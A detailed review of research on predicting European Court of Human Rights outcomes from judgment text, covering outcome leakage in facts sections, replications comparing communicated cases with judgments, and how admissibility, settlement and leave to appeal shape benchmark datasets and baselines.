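Aletras and colleagues used the European Court of Human Rights' own account of the facts as input, and acknowledged that its wording "may be tailor-made to fit a specific preferred outcome". They gave essentially four reasons for still considering it a reasonable, if sometimes crude, substitute for the parties' applications and briefs. Pasquale and Cashwell disputed these reasons in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism* (2018).

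The Court's limited fact-finding powers make it harder to bring in new facts, but it can still choose among the ones it has. Pasquale and Cashwell complain that Aletras and colleagues do not say how far the limit prevents "cherry-picking" (highlighting the helpful facts) or "lemon-dropping" (leaving out the unhelpful ones). Wald's experience also counts against treating this limit as a safeguard, because her court had no fact-finding authority of its own and she still thought its judges had great freedom in retelling the facts.

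The European Court of Human Rights takes most facts from the national courts, which have usually heard the complaint and dismissed it, so more than one decision-maker has checked the account. This is a stronger argument against leakage than its critics allow. Because applicants have generally lost at home, any slant copied from the national judgments should favour the state in both violation and non-violation cases, and so would not help a program tell them apart.

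The Strasbourg court still decides which parts of several national judgments to repeat and at what length. The argument is also weaker when an applicant complains that the authorities never investigated, because there may be no national findings to copy.

Aletras and colleagues infer from the Court's need to appear neutral that it is unlikely to leave out crucial events. They are probably right about the crudest omissions. Pasquale and Cashwell reply that a court which cannot admit to bias has a reason to hide it, which makes the bias harder for researchers to find. Leubsdorf cites the legal scholar Gerald Wetlaufer's view that judges typically deny that their rhetoric is rhetoric. Even without deliberate concealment, a program can predict the outcome from slight differences in wording, which a judge could introduce while trying to be fair.

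Aletras and colleagues say that the parties rarely dispute the facts, but they base this on "a cursory examination" of many cases and give no count. Even if they are right, parties who accept each fact may still object to which facts were selected. The homeowner and the roofer would both accept every sentence in both accounts of their dispute, yet each would object to one of the accounts. Pasquale and Cashwell add that the important question is how the parties described the facts before the Court wrote its version.

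Together these reasons make invented or grossly one-sided facts unlikely. They do much less to rule out selection and emphasis, which were enough to give away the result in the roofing case. Aletras and colleagues concede that indirect bias remains possible and that their assumption needs more evidence.

The timing is less clear-cut at the Court than in Wald's account. According to Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, court staff draft the facts during the proceedings but finish them only after the decision. Some sentences may therefore have been written before anyone knew the result and others may have been added late, but the published judgment doesn't distinguish between them.

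### Facts chosen with a precedent in mind

Oana Ichim, an expert on the Strasbourg court who co-wrote that study, describes how the Court selects facts. Many cases depend on positive obligations, which are duties to take steps to protect people's rights. If the Court is going to find a violation, it may highlight what the national authorities failed to do, but if not, it may use the same obligations to highlight their efforts to bring national law into line with the Convention. When a state has reformed its law but applied it badly, the Court could write either account.

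The Court may also highlight facts to "document" that a case resembles an earlier one or differs from it. Wald reports that American judges do the same, stressing facts that fit a helpful precedent and facts that distinguish the case from an unhelpful one.

Prison cases show how this could leak an outcome. In *Muršić v. Croatia* (2016), the Court held that less than three square metres of floor space per prisoner in a shared cell creates a strong presumption of a violation. The state can rebut it, normally by showing that the shortage was brief and minor, that prisoners could move around enough outside the cell, and that conditions were otherwise decent. A judge who thinks the state has succeeded needs the statement of facts to include the hours prisoners had in the exercise yard and the gym, while one who thinks it has failed can cover them in a line. A model could then learn to associate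 long passages about the gym with "no violation" without learning anything about the presumption.

Ichim's observations are those of one specialist. Santosh and colleagues did not count how often the patterns occur, and their word lists cannot replace such a count. Ichim reviewed words that predicted outcomes in simple models and marked those with no place in legal reasoning. For the task of naming the articles violated, one of the marked words was "stated". The word might reflect doubt about what a party said, but it might just as well be more common in kinds of complaint that involve more testimony. The gym passage is similarly ambiguous, because the government may have described the gym at length in its own observations, which would have put the emphasis in the record before the judges decided.

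## The dispute over predicting the European Court of Human Rights

Researchers have argued since 2016 about how much the wording of Strasbourg judgments helps programs predict the outcomes. The dispute began with a widely reported accuracy of 79 percent, and most later work was an attempt to reproduce, beat or explain that figure.

### The 2016 study

Earlier attempts to predict judges' votes had mostly used information other than text, such as the gravity of the crime or a judge's policy preferences. Aletras and colleagues used only text. They collected 584 cases: 250 on Article 3 of the Convention (torture and inhuman treatment), 80 on Article 6 (fair trial) and 254 on Article 8 (private and family life). The court had found a violation in half the cases in each group.

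Their program measured how often each case used the 2,000 most frequent sequences of one to four words, and it grouped sequences that tend to occur in the same cases into 30 "topics". It took no account of grammar or meaning. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard type of classifier, learned a positive or negative weight for each measure from cases with known outcomes. To judge a new case, the SVM added up the weighted measures and predicted a violation if the total was above zero.

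They scored the program by tenfold cross-validation, which means dividing the cases into ten parts, training on nine, testing on the tenth, and repeating until every part has served as the test set.

| Accuracy by input | Article 3 | Article 6 | Article 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances of the case | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Topics | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Both together | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

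The "circumstances" are the part of the facts section that describes what happened to the applicant. The law section gave the worst results, averaging 0.62, partly because many of the cases had no such section.

Some of the patterns the program learned match well-known trends in the Court's case law. A topic about long prison sentences counted towards "no violation" under Article 3, and one about states failing to enforce their own courts' rulings counted towards "violation" under Article 6.

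Aletras and colleagues also saw some support for legal realism in their results, because the facts predicted outcomes better than the legal arguments did. Legal realists hold that in hard cases judges respond mainly to the facts, while legal formalists hold that judges reach decisions by applying legal rules.

They hedged all of these claims. Their claim about prediction assumed that the text of judgments was a fair substitute for applications and briefs. They also warned that the cases reaching judgment may be the ones where the law is unclear, which would by itself make facts look more important than rules.

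The news coverage left out most of these conditions. The BBC asked in its headline whether AI could replace judges and lawyers, and Newsweek wrote of an artificial intelligence "judge". Legal Futures, a trade publication, titled its article *The robot judge*, but it also quoted Aletras saying that he did not expect AI to replace judges or lawyers.

Legal Futures compared the result with a 2004 project in which a statistical model predicted 75 percent of US Supreme Court outcomes, against 59 percent for leading academics. The comparison is misleading because Aletras and colleagues worked from texts that the Strasbourg court had published with its rulings. According to *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions* (O'Sullivan and Beel, 2019), the American researchers trained their model before the Supreme Court's 2002 term began and checked its predictions against the rulings as they came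 out.

### The first objections

This difference was Pasquale and Cashwell's main complaint in 2018. They compared the study to "predicting" whether a judge had cereal for breakfast from a nutritional analysis of the judge's plate at breakfast. They wrote that a casual reader of the headlines would think anyone with the case filings could now predict the Court's decision four times out of five. They credited Aletras and colleagues with admitting that the Court had written the input, but thought the study's reasons for using it anyway were weak.

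They also doubted that 79 percent was impressive. Guessing gives 50 percent on a balanced set, and they suggested that with enough data on details such as the judges' breakfasts and shirt buttons, some irrelevant pattern might supply the other 29 points. This objection is mostly wrong, because cross-validation tests the program on cases it did not train on, where a pattern that arose by accident in the training cases would usually fail. With 584 cases, luck is not a plausible explanation for 79 percent.

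However, a pattern can hold throughout a collection of cases and still have nothing to do with the law. Pasquale and Cashwell pointed to a topic for Article 8 that included the words "son", "body", "result" and "russian". If many of the collection's Russian cases ended the same way, the word "russian" would help predict the outcomes of the test cases too. Aletras had suggested to journalists that such a program could pick out likely violations for the Court to hear first. Pasquale and Cashwell replied that it might then move Russians ahead of Poles, or sons ahead of daughters, for no legal reason.

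They were also unconvinced by the argument for legal realism. The Court rejects most applications on procedural grounds before judgment, so cases in which a legal rule plainly settled the outcome were mostly missing from the data. And if judges write the facts knowing which version supports their reading of the law, the facts section already contains some legal reasoning. Comparing it with the law section then can't show whether the facts or the law drives decisions.

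Another objection, from Pasquale and Cashwell, is that a method which ignores the meaning of words has little to offer the law. That fairly described counting word sequences, but it does not fit the language models that researchers now test on the same judgments. The complaint about the source of the text applies to both kinds of method.

### A correction and a test on later cases

The first large replication, *Using machine learning to predict decisions* (Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling, 2019; in print 2020), came from the University of Groningen. The researchers could not reproduce the 2016 result exactly because they did not have the application numbers of the 584 cases. When they used the same methods on as many cases or more, their scores were consistently lower.

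They also removed the law section, in which Aletras and colleagues had kept references to the outcome. Paragraph 50 of *Palau-Martinez v. France* (2003), for example, begins "The Court has found a violation of Articles 8 and 14".

Later writers often mention this error, but it probably explains little of the 79 percent. The circumstances alone, without the law section, gave 76 percent. The topics apparently drew on the whole text, so the stray verdicts may have contributed to the other three points. If the verdicts had accounted for most of the accuracy, one would expect the law section to be the best input, but it was the worst. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling reached 77 percent on the same three articles without the law section, using 1,942 cases.

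Their average over nine articles was 75 percent. This figure came from cross-validation, which mixes cases from all years, so a program may train on a case from 2016 and then "predict" one from 2009. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling therefore ran a second experiment on Articles 3, 6 and 8, in which the program trained only on cases older than those it was tested on. They first trained it on cases up to 2013 and tested it on those from 2014–2015 and 2016–2017, then trained it on cases up to 2005 and tested it on those from 2016–2017. Niklaus and colleagues later criticised the 2016 study for mixing years in the same way.

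Average accuracy in these tests was between 58 and 68 percent. It was lowest with the ten-year gap, where much less training data was available. But the smaller training set does not explain the whole drop. When the training data was cut to the size used in the tests on 2014–2017 but the years were mixed again, accuracy hardly fell. Both the law and the disputes change over time. Article 8, for instance, protects people's correspondence, and "correspondence" meant something quite different forty years ago.

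Outcome leakage does not explain this drop, since the Court also wrote the newer texts after deciding the cases. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling considered the objection about leakage and rejected it. They argued that the Court lists the applicant's facts when it communicates a case to the government, and that the facts then "remain unchanged" for several years until the judgment. If so, a program should predict the outcome equally well from the communicated case and from the judgment. All three helped to test this two years later.

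### Two more results from 2019

O'Sullivan and Beel objected that the earlier tests used equal numbers of violations and non-violations. Such balanced sets are convenient for training but do not resemble the output of the European Court of Human Rights. According to its *Overview 1959-2019* (2020), the Court found at least one violation in 84 percent of all its judgments. O'Sullivan and Beel trained programs on balanced sets for 12 articles, then tested them on sets with the same proportions of outcomes as past judgments. They left out the law section and the verdict, and used software that tries 15 kinds of algorithm and keeps the best.

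The programs correctly predicted 68.83 percent of the test cases. A rule that always predicted the outcome that had been more common for the relevant article was correct in 86.68 percent. On Article 6, where 539 of the 595 test cases were violations, the rule was correct in 91 percent.

Nobody would use such a program to guess outcomes, but the text may still contain useful signs. A program that gets 70 percent of violations and 70 percent of non-violations right will score 70 percent on any mix of the two. Always answering "violation" scores 50 percent when half the cases are violations and 87 percent when 87 percent of them are. O'Sullivan and Beel trained their programs on balanced sets, which did not reflect how much more common violations are. Most of the programs' mistakes were violations labelled "no violation".

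In the same year, Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019) got a much better result in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*. They split about 11,500 cases by date, using cases up to 2013 for training and tuning and 2,998 cases from 2014 to 2018 for testing. They also asked a broader question, whether the state had violated any article at all.

They used BERT, a language model from 2018 that can read only about 500 words or word parts at once. When they cut the facts to that length, it failed completely. They then built a hierarchical version that reads each paragraph separately and combines the results. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for an SVM that counted word sequences and 0.40 for the majority baseline.

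Replacing names of people and places with general tags lowered the hierarchical model's score only to 0.80, so the model did not depend much on knowing which country was involved. Identifying which articles were violated was much harder, and the best score was 0.60, measured by F1 pooled across all articles.

Chalkidis and colleagues had apparently solved the problem of predicting later cases with a better model, but like everyone else, they had taken the facts from the judgments. A high score on newer judgments could therefore mean that the model had learned how the Court decides, or only how the Court writes up a case it has already decided.

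### The same cases from two documents

In 2021, Medvedeva and colleagues ran the experiment that could begin to separate the two. They downloaded the Court's communicated cases and used the application numbers to link each one to its final result. This gave them two texts for each case, the summary from before the decision and the facts as the Court published them afterwards. They trained and tested one set of models on the summaries and another on the published facts, using the same cases for both.

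They tested an SVM, the hierarchical BERT, and LEGAL-BERT, which was pretrained on legal texts. In each round, they trained the models on cases decided up to a certain year and had them label cases decided the following year. The training sets were balanced and grew from 640 to 2,264 cases, while the test sets had between 447 and 540.

The table gives macro-F1 scores. Its left half shows the best of the three models on each kind of text, which is not always the same model, and its right half shows the SVM alone.

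| Year tested | Best: judgment | Best: communicated case | Gap | SVM: judgment | SVM: communicated case | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| 2018 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| 2020 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

In four of the five years, the models did far better on the judgments than on the communicated cases. The communicated cases still had some predictive value in 2019, when the SVM predicted about 67 percent of them correctly, compared with about 58 percent for always answering "violation". In 2020, its accuracy was 65 percent, slightly below the 67 percent for that baseline.

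The BERT models clearly beat the SVM on judgments from 2016 to 2019, by up to 0.13, but on communicated cases they were never more than 0.02 ahead and were often behind. This may be the experiment's most important result, because it means that higher scores on judgments, the usual benchmark, are not even a rough sign of better forecasts.

Critics tend to quote 2019, the year with the widest gap between scores on judgments and scores on communicated cases. Medvedeva and McBride, for example, cite the hierarchical BERT's 0.92 and 0.64. The same model scored 0.83 and 0.67 in 2018, and 0.56 and 0.60 in 2020, when it did better on communicated cases, the earlier documents. A fairer summary is that in four of the five years the gap was 0.16 to 0.27 for the best models and 0.11 to 0.14 for the SVM.

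### What the gap proves

Medvedeva and colleagues first checked whether text length explained the difference in results between judgments and communicated cases. The facts sections of the judgments were slightly longer on average, so they cut words from the middle of each one until it was as long as the matching communicated case, and ran the SVM again. Shortening the texts had no consistent effect on the scores, which went from 0.78 to 0.77 for 2018, from 0.79 to 0.83 for 2019 and from 0.62 to 0.61 for 2020.

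They inferred from this that the ruling affects how the Court formulates the facts. That is likely, given what judges say about their own writing, but the length test does not show it. Two texts of the same length can contain different information, and the communicated case has only the applicant's side. If a prisoner complains of a cramped cell and the government later shows that he spent most of the day outside it, a model that uses this fact is using relevant information, not merely a hint in the wording.

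Medvedeva and colleagues acknowledge this one-sidedness and think it explains why F1 scores on communicated cases were higher for violations than for non-violations. The evidence for this is mixed. In 2019, the SVM found 77 percent of the violations and only 53 percent of the non-violations, which fits their explanation. The hierarchical BERT, however, found 63 percent of the violations and 67 percent of the non-violations. Its F1 score was still higher for violations, but only because the test set contained more of them.

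Forecasting had one advantage because the communicated cases, unlike the facts sections, included the Court's questions to the government, which often reveal how the Court sees the complaint. Without those questions, the gap might have been wider.

Another possible explanation, which nobody seems to have ruled out, is that models picked up on the type of document. The "no violation" cases included applications that had failed on their merits at the admissibility stage. Medvedeva and colleagues considered these simply clearer non-violations, which makes sense legally. But admissibility decisions are a different kind of document from judgments, and if the two differ in layout or stock phrases, a model can use those differences to get the label right without learning anything from the events. Communicated cases are all the same kind of document, so this shortcut is not available.

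Medvedeva and colleagues do not report how many "no violation" items came from admissibility decisions, but the number can be roughly estimated for 2019, when the test set had 311 violations and 229 non-violations. If 84 percent of the judgments in it found a violation, as in the Court's overall record, about 59 judgments would have found none, and the other 170 "no violation" items would be admissibility decisions. But 84 percent may be too high for this test set, because the Court's overall record includes many repetitive cases that it never communicated, and these usually end in a violation. Using the 66 percent that Chalkidis and colleagues give for the share of violations in the Court's database, the estimate falls to about 70 admissibility decisions. So between roughly a third and three quarters of the "no violation" items may have come from admissibility decisions.

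This explanation is more plausible because in 2019 the two BERT models scored higher than the SVM despite reading less of each text. The hierarchical BERT scored 0.92 after reading at most the first 128 words or word parts of each of the first eight paragraphs. LEGAL-BERT scored 0.90 after reading only the first 512 in total, while the SVM read everything and scored 0.79. According to Medvedeva and colleagues, the opening paragraphs are generally about the applicant and the procedure, and the events come later. A slanted account of the events can hardly explain such high scores from a part of the text that contains little about them.

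On the judgments in 2020, all three models still found at least 90 percent of the non-violations but only 38 to 46 percent of the violations, labelling the rest "no violation". That could happen if they had learned to associate some feature of style with admissibility decisions, and the feature then began to appear in ordinary judgments.

This explanation is a guess. Medvedeva and colleagues looked for changes in length, vocabulary, format, the mix of states and the Court's policies, and found none. They considered the pandemic an unlikely cause because the events in these cases had happened earlier, and they called the year an anomaly. The models performed worst that year even though they had their largest training set.

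Santosh and colleagues found that models trained on Strasbourg cases can pick up superficial signals from how a dataset was put together, which is a more general reason for caution. Medvedeva and colleagues published their data, so anyone could remove the admissibility decisions and repeat the experiment. If the gap remained, the main explanations left would be hindsight drafting and the government's evidence. A smaller gap would mean that some of the usual evidence for slanted facts reflects differences between document types.

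A cue from the document type would still be outcome leakage, because the Court's decision determines which type of document it publishes. Whatever the cause, a model scored much higher on judgments from 2016 to 2019 than it could with the text available before the decision, so its score on judgments doesn't show that it can forecast decisions.

### The survey and the responses to it

In a 2023 survey, Medvedeva and McBride found that only 12 of 171 papers used data from before the decision. Those 12 papers cover nine courts and report accuracies from 56 to 79 percent. Elsewhere, researchers have reported 98 percent for Strasbourg and 99 percent for French courts. Medvedeva and McBride think that such figures make honest results look like failures and may discourage researchers from publishing them. They also warn that a lawyer or a court might buy a system because of a score it could never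 reach in practice.

The easiest defence is that the dispute is only about the word "prediction", which in machine learning means any output a program gives for an item it has not seen, whether or not it concerns the future. Medvedeva and McBride accept that the two professions use the term differently, but they do not think renaming the task would be enough. Most of these papers say their systems could help legal professionals. But a lawyer advising a client cannot give the system a statement of facts that the court has yet to write, and once the case is over, the lawyer can read the judgment instead.

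They conclude that LexGLUE, CAIL2018 and the Indian ILDC collection are of little or no help in measuring forecasts. They think the safest test is to collect documents from pending cases, record the predictions and wait for the rulings. Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues had already begun something like this with the website described in *JURI SAYS*, which predicts the outcomes of pending Strasbourg cases from communicated cases.

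Some later work, such as *Incorporating Precedents for Legal Judgement Prediction*, accepts that the task is retrospective but defends it as useful for developing models. That defence is reasonable, but it means giving up the claim that made the 2016 study famous, that a model could predict the court's decisions.

Papers also still cite the old results without saying how they were measured. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes a rise in accuracy from 79 percent in 2016 to 82 percent in 2019, but the two figures are not comparable, so the three-point difference does not measure progress. The 2016 figure is accuracy on a balanced set, for one article at a time and with all years mixed. The 2019 figure is a macro-F1 score for violations of any article, on later cases with a different mix of outcomes.

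### Language models since 2025

Chalkidis returned to the subject in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on recent freedom-of-expression cases. The researchers asked the model to reason through each case and decide whether the state had violated Article 10. They tried three sets of instructions: a plain request, a step-by-step method written by a legal expert, and a method the model had worked out from the Court's guide to Article 10.

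On the 22 scored cases, the model was right 82 percent of the time with the plain request and 77 percent with each of the others. Always answering "violation" was also right 77 percent of the time, which is one case fewer than the model's best result. With so few cases, that result is compatible with a true accuracy of either 65 or 90 percent.

Raina and colleagues call the task forecasting, though they acknowledge that the input is the facts as the Court saw them after hearing both sides. They also gave the model a list of the precedents cited in the Court's reasoning, to use where appropriate. Nobody could have had that list before the judgment, and the choice of precedents can hint at the result. Surprisingly, the model did no better with this help, but 22 cases are too few to conclude that the hints were useless.

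The input also lacked information that the judges had. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a case about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, the Court accepted that the restriction had a legal basis because the parties did not dispute it, but the model's input did not include the parties' submissions. With the expert's method, the model gave weight to a lower Turkish court's finding that the restriction was unlawful, even though a higher court had overturned it, and reached only a vague conclusion. A facts section can therefore reveal too much about the outcome and still omit part of the record.

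After models recalled well-known judgments in early experiments, Raina and colleagues tried to avoid memorisation by using cases published from April 2025 onwards. But GPT-5.4's training data runs to the end of August 2025, so the model could have seen about half of the cases. The researchers doubt this mattered much, because few people had discussed these judgments.

They were mainly interested in the quality of the reasoning, which three law students rated against the Court's own. The expert's method produced the most thorough reasoning but was no more accurate. Across all the answers, the ratings were almost unrelated to whether the model got the outcome right.

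Other researchers have moved on to different prediction targets. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for predicting how much money the Court awards for non-financial harm.

The 2021 experiment appears to be the only one that compares both documents for the same Strasbourg cases, and no one seems to have repeated it with a current language model. Its models were small, either read only short texts or just counted words, and learned from at most 2,264 cases. A model trained on most of the Court's published case law might predict outcomes from a communicated case much more accurately, so the best forecasting score of 0.67 is weak evidence of what is possible in 2026.

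## How the choice of cases gives away answers

Most disputes never become test questions, because people drop them, settle them or lose them early, and courts publish only some of the rest. Case selection covers all the filters between a dispute and a dataset: filing, settlement, admissibility, leave to appeal, publication and the builder's sampling.

The choice of cases can help a model guess answers in two ways. It changes how common each answer is, so a model may do well by always giving the more common one. It can also leave clues in the text, such as the name of the panel or a missing section, that show which route a case took, and cases that took the same route often ended the same way. Balancing the answers, the usual remedy, only deals with the first problem.

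### A filter in numbers

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a human rights court and 50 have a well-founded complaint. A filter passes 45 of these 50 and 15 of the other 950. The court then decides all 60 cases correctly, so it finds 45 violations. Always answering "violation" would be right for 5 percent of the applications but 75 percent of the judgments.

The filter is so powerful because it passes 90 percent of the good complaints and only about 1.6 percent of the others, a ratio of 57 to 1:

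odds after the filter = odds before × ratio of the pass rates = (50 ÷ 950) × 57 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 are the same as 75 percent.

Now suppose the court sends routine complaints, the kind it has often upheld, to a panel of three judges and the rest to a panel of seven. Each judgment names its panel. The three-judge panel decides 36 of the 45 "violation" cases and 3 of the 15 "no violation" cases. To balance the set, a builder keeps all 15 "no violation" cases and randomly draws 15 "violation" cases, about 12 of which will come from the three-judge panel.

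| Invented cases | Violation (three judges) | No violation (three judges) | Accuracy of always "violation" | Accuracy of "violation" if three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 50 | 950 | 5% | |
| Judgments | 45 (36) | 15 (3) | 75% | 80% |
| Balanced set | 15 (12) | 15 (3) | 50% | 80% |

After balancing, always answering "violation" scores only 50 percent, but the rule based on the panel still scores 80 percent. Its lead over the baseline grows from 5 points to 30, so a program that had learned only this rule would look more impressive on the balanced set.

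The European Court of Human Rights divides its work in a similar way. A committee of three judges can rule on the merits if well-established case law covers the issue, and the court reports that committees delivered 622 of its 914 judgments in 2025.

### Filing

Courts generally rule only on the claims people bring to them. Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022), in *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, examined how this affects predicting which articles the Strasbourg court found violated. The usual datasets give each article a 1 if the Court found a violation and a 0 if it did not. A 0 can therefore mean that the applicant invoked the article and lost, or that nobody mentioned it. For example, if a prisoner complains only about the size of his cell, his case gets a 0 for freedom of religion because he never raised it.

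A standard model identified the violated articles with an F1 score of 0.75. Valvoda and colleagues then trained the same kind of model to identify the articles that applicants had invoked without success, and it scored 0.10, slightly worse than random guessing at 0.11. The first model had probably learned mainly what each case was about, which helps a lot in predicting the violated articles when most judgments find a violation of something the applicant complained of.

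They also built a model that estimates which articles a lawyer would invoke and then whether the Court would agree. It scored 0.24 on the unsuccessful claims, which is better but still poor.

The application form already lists the claims, so the choice of claims is not outcome leakage. But a high score for naming violated articles is weak evidence that a model can tell a good claim from a bad one.

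### Settlement

*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) makes the classic argument that disputes that reach trial are not representative of all disputes, because the parties settle the clear ones. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) sets out Priest and Klein's model and reviews four decades of work on it.

The model places every dispute on a line according to how careless the defendant was. The legal standard is a point on that line, and the plaintiff wins if the defendant's conduct falls on the wrong side of it. Both parties know the standard, but each has only a rough estimate of where their own dispute lies. From this estimate, each works out the chance that the plaintiff will win. They go to trial if

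P_p − P_d > (C − S) ÷ J

P_p is the plaintiff's estimate of that chance and P_d is the defendant's. C is what a trial would cost the two sides together, S is what settling would cost them, and J is the sum in dispute. If a trial costs €6,000 more than settling and the sum in dispute is €30,000, the two sides go to trial when their estimates differ by more than 20 percentage points.

Such large differences occur mostly in close cases. Suppose the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the legal standard, which gives her a 50 percent chance of winning. The defendant's estimate is one standard deviation (a typical error) better for him, so he puts her chance at 16 percent. The gap is 34 points, and they go to trial. If both estimates shift by two standard deviations in the defendant's favour, the parties disagree about the facts as much as before, but they now put her chance at about 2 percent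 and 0.1 percent. The gap is only about 2 points, so they settle.

Trials therefore cluster around the legal standard, with about equal numbers of cases on each side. As the parties' estimates become more accurate, the share of trials that plaintiffs win approaches 50 percent, whatever the law and the underlying disputes are.

This prediction assumes that the parties have the same amount at stake, make independent errors of similar size, and settle whenever a deal would suit them both. When defendants have more at stake, such as doctors whose reputations are at risk in a malpractice case, the model predicts that plaintiffs will win fewer than half of the trials. Later models assume that one side knows more than the other. If defendants know whether they were careless, the careless ones tend to settle, and those who insist on a trial are more often in the right. Steven Shavell proved in 1996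 that under such a model plaintiffs could win any share of trials.

Priest and Klein also overestimated how many cases settle. They took the settlement rate to be 99 percent because only about 1 percent of American cases went to trial. But judges dispose of many cases without a trial, and Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two thirds. In other countries it is often 20 percent or lower. Real litigation is therefore far from the extreme where the 50 percent prediction holds.

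Nearly all studies find trial win rates other than 50 percent. But Joel Waldfogel found rates close to 50 percent where trials were rare and far from it where they were common, as the model predicts. *Toward a taxonomy of disputes* (Siegelman and Waldfogel, 1999) tested the whole model, including differences in stakes, and found that it fitted four of six types of case.

The evidence for the broader claim, that tried cases are unrepresentative, is much better. It is hard to collect because settled cases leave few records, but Klerman and Lee describe two good tests:

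- David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts review malpractice claim files, including those of settled claims. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10 percent went to trial, compared with 23 percent of those that did not.
- Klerman studied private prosecutions in the thirteenth century, when judges stopped accepting settlements and asked juries for verdicts in settled cases too. The shares of guilty defendants in the settled and unsettled cases were 37 and 82 percent. (The review gives the higher figure for unsettled cases but later describes accusers' success at trial as low, so it may have swapped the two.)

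There is at least one contrary result. Eric Helland, Klerman and Lee compared settlements in New York City with what plaintiffs could expect from a trial, and found almost no difference.

A benchmark built from trial judgments probably contains more close cases than a lawyer sees in ordinary practice, at least where settlement is common. It may therefore be harder than everyday legal work, and its share of wins is weak evidence of how many disputes have merit.

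### Admissibility

At the European Court of Human Rights, judges remove far more cases than settlements do. Aletras and colleagues compare 891 judgments on the merits with roughly 83,700 applications that the Court rejected or struck out. They date both figures to 2015, but the figures are from 2014. The Court's *Analysis of statistics 2014* (2015) reports 891 judgments and 83,675 rejected or struck-out applications for that year, and its *Overview 1959-2016* gives 823 judgments for 2015.

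The comparison also mixes judgments with applications. The 891 judgments covered 2,388 applications, so 2.8 percent of the applications the Court decided in 2014 ended in a judgment, not the 1 percent obtained by dividing judgments by applications.

| Strasbourg, totals for the year | 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Files closed administratively | 25,100 | 8,300 |
| Applications decided by a single judge | 78,660 | 27,488 |
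| Applications communicated to the government | 7,897 | 11,587 |
| Applications struck out after a settlement or a government's declaration | 2,198 | 1,248 |
| Applications decided by judgment | 2,388 | 7,011 |
| Judgments delivered | 891 | 914 |

The European Court of Human Rights delivered almost as many judgments in 2014 as in 2025, but the share of decided applications that ended in a judgment rose from 2.8 to 18 percent. This share can also change quickly. By the Court's figures, it rose from 5 percent in 2016 to 18 percent in 2017.

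Most of the Court's judgments find a violation. Public Radio of Armenia's *European Court delivered 8 judgements against Armenia last year* reports that the Court found at least one violation in 692 of its 823 judgments in 2015, or 84 percent. The share in 2025 was 89 percent. But always answering "violation" would have been right for at most 18 percent of the applications decided in 2025, because the others never got a judgment.

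For anyone thinking of applying to the European Court of Human Rights, the greatest risk is that a single judge will reject the application. A benchmark of judgments contains no such cases. Aletras and colleagues point out that the Court does not report these rejections, so nobody can train a program on their text.

### The missing law sections

The 2016 dataset may show the effect of this filter. Many of its cases had no law section. Aletras and colleagues explain that this happens when the Court finds an application inadmissible, and they counted such cases as "no violation".

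| Article | Cases | "No violation" cases | Cases without a law section | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 250 | 125 | 162 | 37 |
| 6 | 80 | 40 | 52 | 12 |
| 8 | 254 | 127 | 146 | 19 |

The explanation cannot be complete. Half the cases for each article were violations, yet more than half lacked the section. Even if every "no violation" case lacked it, at least 68 violation cases did too. Inadmissibility cannot explain those violation cases, because the Court cannot find a violation on a complaint it has declared inadmissible. Aletras and colleagues also write elsewhere that the Court had decided the merits of the cases they analysed, which is hard to reconcile with many of them being inadmissible.

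Perhaps the script failed to recognise some of the headings. The accuracy scores also suggest that the missing law sections were not very closely related to the outcome. If all 125 "no violation" cases under Article 3 had lacked a law section, a program could have scored 85 percent by answering "no violation" whenever the section was blank. The real program averaged only 62 percent on the law sections.

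Still, a blank section could have been a useful clue, and balancing the outcomes would not have removed it. Because Aletras and colleagues represented a full case by averaging its sections, a blank section could also have affected the program's results on the full text, though not its result on the circumstances alone. The study does not report how many blank sections there were for each outcome, which would show how much of a clue they were.

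### Leave to appeal

Some high courts choose which appeals to hear, and they tend to choose decisions they later overturn. Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates (2007 Present)* counts 47 reversals and 16 affirmances at the US Supreme Court in the term that began in October 2024. That is a reversal rate of 74.6 percent, compared with an average of 71.4 percent since 2007. The Texas Supreme Court affirmed only 24.2 percent of the time in its 2025–2026 term, according to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Supreme Court Statistics*.

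"Always predict reversal" is therefore a strong rule for the modern Supreme Court, and it requires no knowledge of the case. *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) compared this rule with a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The program used a database of coded facts about each case, and the coding may itself involve some hindsight. For each term from 1816 to 2015, the program trained only on earlier terms.

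The model in "A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United ..." correctly predicted about 70.2 percent of 28,080 case outcomes over two centuries. Always predicting reversal would have been right about 40 percent of the time over the same period, because reversals became the more common outcome only in recent decades. Until 1925 the Court had to hear most of the appeals that reached it, which probably helps explain why the rule used to fail.

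Katz and colleagues also tried a fairer baseline, which predicts whichever outcome was more common over the previous ten terms. It scored 67.5 percent. They chose ten terms because that length worked best on the same data, which gives the baseline a small unfair advantage. The program scored less than three points higher and found only half of the reversals.

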